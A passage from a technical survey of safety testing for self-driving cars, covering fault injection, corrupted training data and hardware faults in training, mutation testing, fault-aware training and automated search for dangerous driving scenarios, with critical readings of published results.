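Jha and colleagues also ran 5,000 random injections over several weeks and found no hazards, which sets an upper limit on the hazard rate but does not show that it is zero. This campaign and DriveFI's used different fault models, so DriveFI's higher hazard rate of 82% reflects more severe faults as well as better timing. At least 2,400 of the random injections were bit flips in the chip that ran DriveAV, and the hardware or software could mask these before they reached a command. DriveFI's faults put extreme values directly into the outputs of Apollo's modules.

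The three Apollo scenarios had 295,200 candidate faults, of which at least 460, about one in 640, were confirmed as hazardous. If all 5,000 random injections had come from these candidates, they should have found about eight hazards. Random search would still have been far slower than DriveFI, but it would probably have found some hazards. Single faults of the same 41 types, injected at random moments, are a fairer comparison. These caused no hazards either, which supports the claim that timing matters.

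Nobody simulated the candidates that DriveFI rejected, so the number of hazards it missed is unknown. It checks the safety potential only one time step after the fault, and its weighted sums are a crude approximation of complex software. The result also depends on the expert who designs the network. Moradi, Oakes and Denil propose a similar method in *Machine Learning-assisted Fault Injection* and warn that a naive network may perform poorly and that it is unclear how an expert would notice missing knowledge. The faults that DriveFI selects can reveal real weaknesses, but finding only a few is weak evidence that the car is safe.

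### Learning from earlier injections

Other tools learn which faults are dangerous by trying them. Moradi, Oakes and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring Fault Parameter Space Using Reinforcement Learning-Based Fault Injection*, tested a simulated adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a safe distance from the one ahead. A reinforcement-learning agent chose a false value for the speed sensor and the time at which the sensor would get stuck on it. The reward was

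(10 / distance to the car ahead)² + 0.1 × speed − time

with the distance capped at 200 metres. The first term is 0.04 at 50 metres and 4 at 5 metres, so the agent gets credit for a near miss and can improve on it.

In 100 simulations, the agent found 19 critical faults, while random injection found three. The agent found its first after three simulations, compared with an average of 15 for random injection. These counts leave out the work of designing the reward and the agent, which took trial and error. The agent also chose similar fault values repeatedly, so the 19 faults may represent only a few distinct weaknesses. Moradi and colleagues point out that finding no critical fault does not prove that none exists. *Fault Identification using Fault Injection with Domain Knowledge-Guided Reinforcement Learning* describes a later version that also beat random injection on an emergency braking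 system.

*DELFASE* (Sedaghatbaf, Moradi and colleagues, 2022) used a pair of neural networks to search for critical faults in a similar cruise control. One network proposes faults, and the other learns to predict which ones are critical. Each fault adds an error to the acceleration command, and the networks choose its size, start time and duration. In each of 100 rounds, the tool simulated 128 proposed faults and used 32 of the results for training. It picked these 32 either at random or by an active method that favoured faults unlike earlier ones and those whose outcome was hard to predict.

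| Method | Critical faults in the first 1,280 | Critical faults in all 12,800 |
|---|---|---|
| Random injection | 135 (10.5%) | 1,305 (10.2%) |
| Networks, random training choice | 0 | 10,328 (80.7%) |
| Networks, active training choice | 386 (30.1%) | 11,425 (89.2%) |

The paper calls these percentages fault coverage, but they give the share of injected faults that were critical, not the share of all critical faults that the tool found. A tool that proposed thousands of slight variations on one critical fault would score close to 100%. The active method discourages such repetition in the training data, but the score does not measure repetition.

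The search was also easy because one random fault in ten was critical. At DriveFI's rate of one in 640, the first 1,280 random faults would include about two critical ones, which is very little to learn from. A reward that gives credit for near misses, like that of Moradi and colleagues, should help more when hazards are rare.

Because the tools deliberately pick dangerous faults, none of these percentages is a failure rate. An 89% hazard rate measures how well the search finds hazards, not the risk on the road.

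### Fault tests written by language models

In industry, people still write many of these tests by hand. The page for *TeFoSa*, a fortiss research project commissioned by a car-software company, describes hand-written hardware-in-the-loop tests as current practice and warns that they increasingly miss dangerous edge cases. Safety requirements are written in ordinary language, so researchers have tried using language models to turn them into tests.

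Abboush, Hatahet and Rausch (2025), in *LLMs-Powered Real-Time Fault Injection*, use a language model in two steps. The model first classifies a requirement as concerning a sensor or an actuator, such as the brakes, and then selects where to inject the fault. For example, a requirement about unreliable speed data should lead to a fault in the speed sensor. The best model, GPT-4o, had F1 scores of 88% on the first step and 97.5% on the second. An F1 score combines the share of the model's choices that are correct with the share of correct answers that it finds.

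Both scores measure agreement with the researchers' own labels, not whether a test reveals a dangerous weakness. In the first step, GPT-4o was right for 90% of the 134 requirements. Because 97 of them were about sensors, always answering "sensor" would have been right 72% of the time. In the second step, the model picked one or two sensors from a list of five. Requirements often mention the relevant quantity, so the task is partly reading comprehension.

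They also don't cover timing, which an engineer chooses. When the team ran one of the tests on real hardware, the system tolerated a delayed accelerator-pedal signal during the first 120 seconds, but between 175 and 375 seconds the same fault disturbed the engine speed enough to violate the requirement. The fault's location was the same in both periods, so a test that injected it only in the first could have passed.

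*FaultGene* (Yuan and Kurdahi, 2026) uses a language model to write a complete simulator program from a driving scenario and a description of a fault, including its timing and severity. Without special training, 68% of the model's programs compiled and 81% of those ran to the end, which is about 55% of the total. After training on 600 corrected examples, about 89% of its programs compiled and ran to the end.

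Yuan and Kurdahi compared the results with those of hand-made tests, because a program that runs is not necessarily a good test. The table shows how often a car completed its task when the system lost some camera frames.

| Task | Frames lost | Hand-made tests | Generated tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following a vehicle | 1% | 99.6% | 97.9% |
| Following a vehicle | 10% | 94.2% | 92.4% |
| Overtaking | 1% | 97.1% | 94.8% |
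| Overtaking | 10% | 54.6% | 62.3% |

The generated tests correctly show that overtaking is the more sensitive task, but they make overtaking look safer than the hand-made tests do when 10% of frames are lost. They are therefore more useful for finding weak points than for estimating success rates. In both sets of tests, bit flips did the least harm in the perception software and the most in the control software, which has fewer later steps that could correct them.

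Yuan and Kurdahi estimate that the trained model cuts preparation from 12 hours to 10 minutes for each type of fault. For 1,000 runs with 20 types of fault, this would reduce the total only from 440 hours to 203, because the runs take as long as before. The estimate leaves out the work of building the training examples, which relied on hand-made tests.

### Errors in what the car perceives

Engineers can also bypass the sensors and the neural network by injecting faults directly into the list of objects that the perception software passes to the control software. They can delete a pedestrian from the list, add one who does not exist or move one to the wrong place. The test is the same whether the error would come from a flipped bit, a dirty lens or a gap in the training data.

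Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2026), in *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, call such errors hallucinations. They simulated a self-driving car crossing a one-way street while five other cars approached with right of way. The control software predicts gaps in the traffic and adjusts the car's speed to cross in one of them. The team ran 8,695 normal simulations and 9,661 with one of six types of error. About 1% of the normal runs ended in a collision.

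| Error | What the control software receives | Collision odds compared with normal runs |
|---|---|---|
| Missed detection | One car is missing | 5.2 times |
| Blind region | All cars in part of the view are missing | 4.9 times |
| Angular drift | Positions are rotated | 2.5 times |
| Phantom | A car that does not exist | 2.2 times |
| Delay | Old positions | 1.8 times |
| Linear drift | Distances are too long or too short | 1.5 times (not statistically significant) |

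Missing objects were the most dangerous errors, and the length of an error mattered here too. A delay of 0.29 seconds had no significant effect on collisions, but a delay of 0.58 seconds tripled the odds of one. Errors that could last for a whole run multiplied the odds by 3.9, and intermittent errors multiplied them by 2.3.

Many of the details depend on this particular street. Rotating positions 25 degrees to the right raised the collision odds sevenfold, but rotating them to the left had no significant effect. Deleting or inventing the third car in the line lowered the odds to about a quarter of normal, probably because of how the traffic was timed. The simulations included no pedestrians. The control software was also deliberately simple, and a system that tracks objects over time might cope much better with intermittent errors.

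The odds ratios also understate the danger of an error that actually occurs. For errors that could last a whole run, a random draw at the start determined whether the run would contain one. The probability was between 1% and 50%, and on average only about 18% of these runs contained an error.

This makes another result hard to explain. In the same runs, the average closest distance to another car was 1.73 metres shorter than the normal 8.62 metres. Even if the distance had been zero in every run with an error, the average would have fallen by only about 1.6 metres, so the normal and injected runs probably differed in some other way. The collision results look more reliable, because error probabilities of 1% and 5% made no significant difference and 50% raised the odds of a collision by a factor of 8.5.

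Tests of this kind don't need a model of the sensor or the chip, so engineers can run them before the detector exists. However, the engineers have to decide how often errors occur and how long they last. Faults injected into the network can supply realistic patterns, such as the stuck bit that erased up to 64% of correct detections for as long as it was present. Independent random misses are a poor substitute because they rarely last long enough to matter. Even if SMIRK missed each image with a probability of 50%, the chance of missing 28 in a row, enough to cause a collision on the open, dry road, would be about one in 270 million.

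## Injecting faults into training data, training runs and models

Engineers inject faults into a finished car to see how it behaves when something breaks on the road. They also inject faults while building the model, for four reasons. They corrupt data to see how well a training pipeline handles it, and they simulate broken chips to see how hardware faults affect a training run. They plant mistakes in a model or its training program to check whether the tests detect them. They also train networks with faults present so that the networks learn to tolerate them. A good result in one of these experiments is little evidence of how the others would turn out.

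### Corrupted data

Halvari, Nurminen and Mikkonen (2020), in *Testing the Robustness of AutoML Systems*, measured how faults such as tilted cameras and dusty lenses affect models that AutoML has selected. They used dpEmu, a tool that adds artificial faults to a data set at a chosen level, and tested three AutoML systems. TPOT evolves combinations of conventional algorithms, H2O often merges many models into one, and AutoKeras searches for a neural network and can also crop and mirror the training images to add variety.

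Each system had a fixed time, between 15 minutes and six hours, to find a model for either a data set of 1,797 tiny images of handwritten digits or one of 70,000 small grey images of clothes. The researchers added random noise or rotation to the training images, the test images or both, at six levels, the lowest being zero. The table gives the accuracy on the ten classes of clothes at one fairly high noise level.

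| System | Trained clean, tested clean | Trained clean, tested noisy | Trained noisy, tested noisy | Trained noisy, tested clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoKeras, extra variety | 94.5% | 15.9% | 85.1% | 74.4% |
| AutoKeras | 92.5% | 28.3% | 81.2% | 83.3% |
| H2O | 90.5% | 44.9% | 82.1% | 83.8% |
| TPOT | 88.2% | 49.2% | 78.2% | 80.1% |

The system with the best accuracy on clean images did worst on noisy ones, where it was barely better than guessing. Halvari and colleagues suggest making robustness an explicit goal in the design of future AutoML tools.

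Training on noisy images helped a great deal here, but it lowered accuracy on clean images by 7 to 20 percentage points. With the much smaller set of digits, it could even reduce accuracy on noisy images. TPOT's accuracy on noisy digits was 88.7% after training on clean images and 83.8% after training on noisy ones, probably because the noise left too few usable examples. AutoKeras with extra variety was less accurate on images that were either cleaner or noisier than those it had trained on.

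These figures are the best of several runs, so they are slightly better than typical results. Each image also shows only one object. The rotation tests turned images by up to 180 degrees, whereas a car's camera might slip by two or three, so a project would need to base its fault levels on its own cameras. Newer tools cover more kinds of fault. *Machine Learning Data Suitability and Performance Testing Using Fault Injection Testing Framework* (2023) presents one for use in several fields, and *Scalability and Maintainability Challenges and Solutions in Machine Learning* (2025), a literature review, describes another for programs written in TensorFlow.

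Engineers who inject wrong labels, which Halvari and colleagues did not test, also need a test set with correct labels to measure the real damage. Suppose they delete the boxes around 5% of pedestrians in both the training and the validation images. Each of those pedestrians that a detector still finds counts as a false alarm, so the search will favour detectors that overlook them.

### Hardware faults during training

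A random hardware fault in the computer that trains the detector can alter the weights. If it does, the fault becomes systematic because the manufacturer copies the weights into every car, whereas a hardware fault in one car affects only that car.

Each training step has a forward pass, which calculates the model's outputs and the loss, and a backward pass, which calculates gradients. A gradient measures how the loss would change if a weight changed. An optimiser uses the gradients to update the weights. A wrong value in the forward pass lasts only for that step unless it distorts the gradients, but a wrong gradient can change the weights directly. When several chips share the work, they average their gradients, which dilutes an error in one of them. With 16 chips, averaging shrinks an error of 0.16 to 0.01, but an error of 10¹⁰ is still enormous.

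The best measurements come from language models, because their training runs are large enough for hardware faults to be a regular problem. In *LLM-PRISM*, Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues (2026) trained two small language models 7,664 times on 16 chips, simulating a defect in one of them. They took the error patterns from circuit-level simulations of the same type of chip. In 57–76% of the runs, depending on the model and number format, the trained model's performance at predicting text was within 1% of that of a model trained without faults.

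In some of the other runs, the loss rose sharply and never recovered. In others, it settled a little too high without setting off any alarm. In still others, the loss looked normal throughout while the weights moved steadily away from their fault-free values. Some models with near-normal loss did worse on separate language tests, so a normal loss curve does not rule out damage.

Faults in 1% of training steps or fewer had no measurable effect on how well the models predicted text, while faults in 5% or more did. Early faults did more harm than late ones. With the 16-bit number format FP16, 11% of the smaller model's runs ended with altered quality and 17% crashed, compared with 0.5% and 42% with an 8-bit format. Crashes waste computing time, but a crashed run doesn't produce a bad model that could end up in a car.

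*Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) used real defective machines instead of simulated faults. Identical models were trained on healthy machines and on 15 that had failed a cloud provider's checks. Errors in the gradients never exceeded 5.1% of the gradients' overall size. The training loss stayed almost the same, but the weights gradually diverged from those of the models trained on healthy machines.

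Weight drift does not necessarily make a model worse. When the team adapted an existing model to a question-answering task, retraining on a healthy machine with the examples in a different order changed 6.7% of the answers, while training on all but one of the defective machines changed 6.2% or fewer. On the remaining machine, the loss jumped near the end of training and the final model got every question wrong, compared with 90.8% accuracy on healthy hardware. On other machines, the loss had similar jumps earlier in training but recovered.

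Researchers disagree about which faults are worst, partly because their set-ups differ. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, trained on a single chip and found that faults in the backward pass did by far the most harm. Some of these faults raised the size of the gradients from about 2 to as much as 10¹⁹. Tyagi and colleagues used 16 chips that averaged their weight gradients, and found that errors in those gradients did little damage. Errors in the signals that the backward pass sends from layer to layer did more harm because they spread before any averaging.

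The size of a fault's first disturbance is also a poor guide to its lasting effect. In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) corrupted different parts of small language models. Most faults in the forward pass caused a large jump in the loss that later faded. Faults in the calculation that decides which words the model relates to each other barely moved the loss at first but left the largest difference at the end of training.

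Defective hardware could also mislead an AutoML search. *Connecting the Impact of Silent Data Corruption with Different Training Characteristics* (Pei, Lausen and Karypis, 2025) compared three learning rates on 12 defective machines. At the lowest rate, the worst machine raised the final loss by only 0.17%. At the highest rate, five machines gave clearly worse results and training on one broke down completely. The highest rate was the best of the three on healthy hardware, so a search that tried it on a defective machine might have rejected it.

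For a small project, the risk in any one run is low. Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, monitored 35 million GPU-hours of training at ByteDance and found 18 incidents, only three of which caused a visible training failure. At that rate of one incident per 1.9 million GPU-hours, a job on 10,000 chips would have one about every eight days, which fits Google's reports of one every week or two. A pedestrian detector that takes 1,000 GPU-hours to train would have about a one in 1,900 chance of an incident, and an AutoML search of 100,000 GPU-hours would have about a 5% chance.

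Machines varied widely around these averages, since the incidents came from just 13 faulty chips. Checking the hardware once is not enough. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), another study at ByteDance, examined 23 defective chips and found that standard stress tests missed more than 60% of such devices. About 40% of the defects first appeared roughly a year after installation.

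Lei and colleagues' monitoring slowed training by 0.86%. Engineers with a small detector can more simply train it twice on different machines, with the software set to give identical results, and compare the weights bit by bit. This doubles the computing but reveals any corruption that occurred in only one run.

### Grading tests with planted faults

Mutation testing measures the tests rather than the product. In conventional software, a program makes small changes to the code, such as turning "brake if the time to collision is under four seconds" into "over four seconds". Each changed copy is a mutant, and the rule for making the change is a mutation operator. If at least one test fails on a mutant, the tests have "killed" it. The result is a score:

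mutation score = mutants killed / all mutants

Some mutants behave exactly like the original. No test can kill those, so engineers try to leave them out.

Neural networks need different mutation operators because most of their behaviour is not in the code. *DeepMutation* (2018) proposed two groups. Operators that act before training change the data or the training program, for example by mislabelling images, removing examples or deleting a layer. Operators that act after training change the finished network, for example by altering its weights. The second group takes much less computation because it needs no retraining. But *Fault Localisation and Repair for DL Systems* (2025) notes that these operators are not based on real mistakes and that the resulting scores respond less to changes in the quality of the test set. It uses DeepCrime, a tool whose operators come from a study of real faults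 made by developers.

A useful mutant of the pedestrian detector would be trained without any images of children. If the test set contains no children either, the mutant will probably do as well as the original and survive, which exposes the gap in the tests. If 10 of 1,000 test pedestrians are children and the mutant misses five more of them than the original does, its overall miss rate rises by half a percentage point, which is easily mistaken for ordinary variation between training runs.

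Because of this variation, comparing one mutant with one original is not enough. Suppose the original detector has an average miss rate of 4.0% over many training runs, with a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points, and a mutant averages 4.3% with the same standard deviation. If engineers train each once, the mutant will look better about 24% of the time. The usual remedy, from Jahangirova and Tonella, is to train both several times and count the mutant as killed only if the drop in performance is statistically significant.

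Whether the test kills the mutant then depends on the number of training runs. In this example, a standard t-test at the 5% level would kill the mutant about 29% of the time with five runs of each version, 56% with ten and 87% with 20. With ten runs, two teams could easily reach opposite conclusions about the same mutant. *A Probabilistic Framework for Mutation Testing in Deep Neural Networks* (2022) describes this flakiness in the published test. More runs make the result more stable, but testing 100 mutants with 20 runs each takes 2,000 training runs. With enough runs, even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant, so engineers should also set a minimum size for the drop.

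*A Probabilistic Framework* also reports a dispute over whether changes to the training data are proper mutants. On one view, the training data are like a test suite that the network has to pass, so removing some of them changes the tests rather than the product. The dispute matters little to a safety project, because leaving out images of children is a realistic mistake and the engineers need to know whether their tests would reveal it.

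### Estimating how many faults remain

An older technique uses planted faults to estimate the number of real ones. Suppose engineers plant 50 faults in a program, and the tests find 40 of them along with 12 real faults. The tests found 80% of the planted faults. If they also found 80% of the real ones, the total is

12 / 0.8 = 15

and three real faults remain. Even then, chance alone leaves a wide range. With a detection rate of 80%, finding 12 is consistent with any total from 12 to about 20.

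The bigger problem is the assumption that planted and real faults are equally easy to find. If the tests find only 40% of the real faults, there are 30 in total and 18 remain. Mutation testing relies on a weaker version of this assumption, which *DeepMetis* (2021) describes as tests able to expose artificial faults also being able to expose real ones. *DeepMutation* left to future work the question of how closely its mutants resemble human mistakes.

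There are good reasons to doubt that planted and real faults are equally easy to find in neural networks. The real faults that remain late in a project are ones developers have already missed, while many planted faults are crude. The way mutants are selected can widen this difference. *Fault Localisation and Repair for DL Systems* kept only mutants that the supplied test data had killed. That makes sense for comparing repair tools, but the same tests would find 100% of those mutants, and the formula would then give an estimate of zero remaining real faults. DeepCrime's operators imitate the right kinds of mistake, but this does not show that tests find the imitations as often as the real faults.

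It is also unclear what counts as one fault. A detector trained on too few night images might miss people in dark coats, cyclists and children. Engineers could call this one fault or several, so the estimate of 15 has no clear meaning for such a network. Mutation scores are more useful for comparing two test sets, or for finding a specific gap such as the missed children. Engineers could also check the assumption by reintroducing mistakes they have already fixed and comparing how often the tests find these with how often they find the planted ones.

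### Training with faults present

In fault-aware training, the program injects hardware faults during the forward pass and trains the network to give the right answer despite them. This discourages the network from relying heavily on any single value. Zahid, Gambardella and colleagues (2020) found in *FAT* that networks trained this way tolerated errors much better than the original networks.

*Mitigating multiple single-event upsets during deep neural network inference using fault-aware training* (2025) reports that fault-aware training let one network withstand over 50% more faults, and another three times as many, before losing one percentage point of accuracy. Accuracy without faults did not change. However, the researchers left out faults in the networks' 32-bit parts, including some of the most damaging, because the errors could be large enough to make training unstable. They assumed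 that hardware would protect those parts.

Permanent defects allow a different approach. If one bit of a 4-bit weight is stuck, the weight can take only eight of its 16 values. *Regularization-based Framework for Quantization-, Fault- and Variability-Aware Training* (2025) moves each weight to the nearest value still available and trains the network to make up for the difference. One image classifier with 4-bit weights tolerated stuck faults in up to 20% of its bits, and a 3-bit version tolerated up to 30%. The method requires knowing which bits are stuck, so it could make a chip with known defects usable but is less useful against a defect that appears while the car is on the road.

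Fault-aware training can reduce accuracy when there are no faults and uses a lot of energy for large networks, according to *ESupNNet* (2026), which proposes a separate network to detect errors instead. For a pedestrian detector, even a small loss of accuracy could outweigh the benefit, because hardware faults are rare and a higher miss rate affects every journey.

There is little evidence that the tolerance extends to other kinds of fault. Zahid and colleagues describe their networks as resilient to specific fault models, and the experiment with the two networks injected equal numbers of faults in training and testing. AutoKeras's narrow tolerance of noise is a reason for caution, although image noise is not a hardware fault. A network trained on single bit flips may not cope with a scheduler fault that corrupts 32 calculations at once. Engineers can check this by reserving some fault types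 for the final test, as they do with images.

Another drawback, according to *ESupNNet*, is that engineers who apply the method to a network they have already validated must repeat its safety tests, including those unrelated to hardware faults.

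## Generating tests automatically

Engineers have to retest a pedestrian detector every time they retrain it, and traffic produces far more situations than anyone could write tests for by hand. They therefore use programs to generate many of the tests.

A test combines an input with an oracle, a rule for deciding whether the result is correct (Fontes and Gay, 2022, *The Integration of Machine Learning into Automated Test Generation*). The input can be a single image, with the rule that the detector must find the pedestrian in it. It can also be a scenario, such as a child running out from behind a van, with the rule that the car must not hit the child.

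Some test generators search for failures so that engineers can fix them. Others try to cover the conditions in which the system will operate, so that engineers know where it works. A generator that does one well may do the other badly. A search for failures may produce the same collision at dusk a hundred times and include no tests in rain, while a set of tests that covers every kind of weather may contain only easy cases.

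### Altered images

The method that takes the least work starts with an image that already has a label, such as one marking where a pedestrian is. A program adds fog or blur, or covers part of the pedestrian with a parked car. The pedestrian is still in the same place, so nobody has to label the new image.

In *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, Sahu and Carlan (2024) used altered images to test a network that recognises stop signs. It missed 3.33% of the signs in the original images and 32.6% after a program added snow. They also tested a network that marks railway tracks. Its score for the overlap between predicted and true areas fell from 57.7% to 43.9% in artificial fog, and to under 5% with random noise.

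These are large drops, and the 32.6% is a good reason to collect real images of snow. It is a poor estimate of the miss rate in a real snowstorm, though, because artificial snow is only a layer on top of a photograph and does not bury the kerb or change what pedestrians wear. If artificial fog is so heavy that it hides a pedestrian completely, every camera-based detector will fail, and engineers will learn nothing about their own.

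*DeepXplore* (2017) doesn't need labels. It runs several similar networks on each altered image and keeps the image if at least one network gives a different answer from the rest. This works only if the networks make different mistakes, because the program discards the image if they all overlook the same child.

### Searching for the worst scenario

Engineers also generate complete scenarios and run them in a simulator, because whether the car hits someone depends on a sequence of images and on how the car moves. A search program varies the scenario's parameters much as AutoML varies hyperparameters, except that it looks for the worst result instead of the best. Bayesian optimisation works here too, but many published searches use evolutionary algorithms.

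Suppose the car is driving at 50 km/h when a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van, three metres to the side of the car's path. The program can vary the walking speed, the light and when the pedestrian steps out, measured in seconds before the car would reach the crossing point if it didn't brake. It searches for values that minimise the smallest distance between the car and the pedestrian.

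In this simplified example, the brakes slow the car at 8 m/s². The detector takes 0.2 seconds to recognise the pedestrian at 1,000 lux, roughly the light of an overcast day, and 0.4 seconds longer for every tenfold drop in light. The search program has no access to these figures and uses only the distances the simulator returns.

| Iteration | Walking speed | Steps out | Light | Smallest distance |
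|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 m/s | 3.5 s before | 1,000 lux | 33.8 m |
| 1 | 2.0 m/s | 2.0 s before | 1,000 lux | 12.9 m |
| 1 | 1.5 m/s | 2.8 s before | 100 lux | 18.5 m |
| 2 | 2.0 m/s | 2.0 s before | 100 lux | 7.4 m |
| 2 | 1.5 m/s | 1.7 s before | 1,000 lux | 8.8 m |
| 2 | 1.5 m/s | 2.8 s before | 30 lux | 15.6 m |
| 3 | 2.0 m/s | 1.7 s before | 100 lux | 3.2 m |
| 3 | 1.5 m/s | 1.7 s before | 30 lux | 0.3 m |
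| 3 | 2.0 m/s | 1.4 s before | 100 lux | 0 m (collision at 14 km/h) |

The first three scenarios are random. The program keeps the two with the smallest distances, 12.9 and 18.5 metres, and makes three new scenarios by mixing their values and changing some of them. For example, the first scenario in the second iteration combines the speed and timing of one parent with the dimmer light of the other. After the second iteration, the best two scenarios have distances of 7.4 and 8.8 metres, and one of their offspring ends in a collision.

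This collision is useful to the engineers because the car could have avoided it. At 1,000 lux it would have stopped 4.6 metres short, so the cause is slow detection in poor light. If the search continued, it would favour pedestrians who step out later and later. When a pedestrian steps out less than about 1.07 seconds before the car arrives, the car cannot stop in time even in good light. Engineers can exclude most of these unavoidable collisions by limiting how late the pedestrian can step out.

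The choice of objective also matters. In the first eight scenarios, the car stops and the pedestrian walks past in front of it, so the smallest distance depends only on the timing and the light, and gives the program no information about the effect of walking speed. Walking speed does matter in the last scenario, where a pedestrian walking at 1.0 m/s would still have been over a metre from the car's path when the car arrived.

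The distance is also zero for every collision, whether the car is moving at 14 km/h or 50 km/h. *OpenSBT* (2023), a software framework for such searches, uses the car's speed at the moment of the smallest distance as a second objective in its examples with a pedestrian.

### Searches on emergency braking systems

*Testing Vision-Based Control Systems Using Learnable Evolutionary Algorithms* (Ben Abdessalem, Nejati and colleagues, 2018) searched a much larger space. The emergency braking system it tested, like SMIRK, has a sensor that locates objects and a camera that recognises pedestrians. Four variables described the surroundings (road shape, rain or snow, fog, and visibility), and five described how the car and the pedestrian moved. The surroundings alone had 11,242 combinations. At 1.2 minutes per simulation, running each combination once would take over nine days.

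The researchers compared an ordinary evolutionary search with a version that also used decision trees. Every few rounds, this version fitted a tree that divided all the scenarios so far by conditions such as a curved road or a walking speed above 7.2 km/h. It then searched inside the branches where most scenarios were critical. In 15 runs of 24 hours each, the ordinary search found 411 distinct critical scenarios and the version with trees found 731.

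Engineers could also read the dangerous conditions from the trees. In one region, the car drove faster than about 36 km/h on a curve, where pedestrians come into the camera's view late. A wider camera angle or a second camera might help. Each tree described only one to three such regions, so the 731 scenarios probably represent far fewer separate weaknesses.

However, a scenario counted as critical only if the system recognised the pedestrian with a certainty above 50% and the car still hit them at more than 30 km/h. The search therefore ignored collisions in which the camera missed the pedestrian. *Reflections on Surrogate-Assisted Search-Based Testing* (2023), which replicated this kind of search, explains that such cases are failures of object detection rather than the braking system. Engineers who want to test the detector would have to reverse the certainty condition.

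*SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent search that addresses the computing demands of simulation. It tested Autoware Mini, open driving software that a university runs on a real car, in a scenario where a pedestrian crosses a straight road. The search varied the car's speed, the pedestrian's speed and the distance at which the pedestrian started to cross. The car failed if it came within a metre of the pedestrian while still moving.

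SimFusion uses two simulators. The detailed one computes lidar data and vehicle physics. The simple one is 1.8 times as fast, but it gives the driving software the true positions of all objects and uses a cruder model of the car's motion. SimFusion first runs a sample of scenarios in both and trains a classifier to predict when the simulators will agree. During the search, it uses the simple simulator where it expects agreement and the detailed one otherwise. The table gives averages over six three-hour searches. The surrogate predicts some outcomes so that the search can skip those simulations.

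| Search | Scenarios tried | Failures confirmed in the detailed simulator | Share of failure types found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple simulator only | 663 | 17 | 23% |
| Detailed simulator only | 360 | 76 | 60% |
| Detailed simulator with surrogate | 310 | 164 | 11% |
| SimFusion | 410 | 247 | 94% |

The search with the surrogate found twice as many failures as the plain detailed search but far fewer types, so most of its failures fell into a few types. SimFusion found the most failures and the most types, although its failures were spread less evenly over the types than those of the plain detailed search. The types come from grouping the failures that these four methods found, so the 94% is not a share of all the ways the car could fail.

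### Adaptive stress testing

The searches described so far set a few values before the scenario starts. In adaptive stress testing, a learning agent controls the pedestrian at every time step and looks for the most likely way to cause a failure. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, 2018) applies the method to a system that prevents aircraft collisions. It argues that engineers need to know which failures are most likely because complex traffic makes it impossible to eliminate them all.

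Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, tested a simple driving program that approaches a pedestrian crossing at 40 km/h. At each step, the agent chooses the pedestrian's acceleration and the error in the car's sensor readings. It then receives a reward:

- 0 if there is a collision
- −10,000 − 1,000 × distance to the pedestrian in metres, if the run ends without a collision
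- −log(1 + M) at every other step

M measures how far the agent's choice is from normal behaviour, here a pedestrian who keeps a steady course and a sensor without errors. The penalty is zero for normal behaviour, about 0.7 when M is 1, and about 2.4 when M is 10. A run without a collision receives a huge penalty, so the agent first learns to cause a collision. The small penalties for unusual behaviour then push it toward collisions that need the least of it.

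Koren and colleagues compared an agent based on tree search with one based on deep reinforcement learning, which uses a neural network. In all three variants of the scenario, deep reinforcement learning found a more likely collision. They also report that it needed less than 1% as many simulator steps as tree search. This is true for two variants, but in the third it needed 800,000 steps to tree search's 1.85 million, or 43%. Each tree search total also covers 100 runs, so a single run in the third variant averaged only about 18,500 steps.

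Only one of the three collisions revealed a fault in the driving program, which ignored anyone who had not yet stepped onto the road. In the other two, the pedestrian turned and walked into the car. Koren and colleagues suggest counting only collisions for which the car is responsible, but this requires a formal definition of blame.

Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, describe the same tendency to find unavoidable collisions, and another to find the same type of failure repeatedly. When they built knowledge about driving into the search, it found a larger and more varied set of failures.

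The "most likely" failure is also only as realistic as the model of normal behaviour. In Koren and colleagues' model, pedestrians on average keep walking as if the car were not there, whereas many real people would stop or hurry. A collision's probability in the model may therefore be much higher or lower than its probability on the road.

Lee describes how to extend the method to search for failures that occur in one system but not in another. Engineers could use this on a retrained detector to search directly for pedestrians that the old version found and the new one misses.

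### Generated traffic and language models

Engineers can replace hand-written assumptions about road users with a generative model trained on recorded traffic. The model learns how the positions of cars and pedestrians change from moment to moment, and each sample from it is a new traffic scenario. Because most recorded traffic is uneventful, most samples are too, and a program has to steer the model toward dangerous scenarios. Diffusion models, which turn random noise into data in many small steps, suit this because the program can push each step toward paths that nearly cross.

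Language models turn plain-language descriptions into scenarios. Several tools combine them with other methods. *Chat2Scenic* (2026) works in repeated rounds and looks up relevant material for the language model. In *AnchorDrive* (2026), a language model first plays out a scenario, and a diffusion model then regenerates it. This division makes sense because language models are good at proposing events but have no built-in physics, while a model trained on recordings tends to produce natural movement.

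In *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026), the language model drafts a formal specification in signal temporal logic, a notation for conditions on measurements over time. For example, a formula could require that the pedestrian comes within one metre of the car at some point in the first three seconds and never moves faster than 3 m/s. A program can check whether a scenario satisfies such a formula and calculate how close it comes to doing so.

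*KG-ASG* (2026) uses knowledge about collisions to generate scenarios in a closed loop, where the other road users respond to what the tested car does. A cyclist replayed from a recording would keep to the same path even after the car had swerved into it. Learned world models also generate the camera images, predicting each one from the previous images and the car's actions. They can be used to test the detector on scenes that nobody has built in a simulator, but a pedestrian who disappears between two images may be an error in the generated images rather than an event that the detector should handle.

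A generated scenario can run to the end and still be physically impossible. Engineers can check for this by calculating speeds and accelerations from the positions. For example, if a pedestrian moves three metres between two images taken a tenth of a second apart, the pedestrian's speed is 108 km/h and the scenario is unusable. Engineers can also calculate whether a car with a perfect detector could have stopped in time.

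Novelty needs a separate check, because a model trained on recordings can reproduce one almost exactly. Engineers can measure how far each new scenario is from the training recordings and existing tests, and group the failures by type as Sorokin and colleagues did.

### Combinations of conditions

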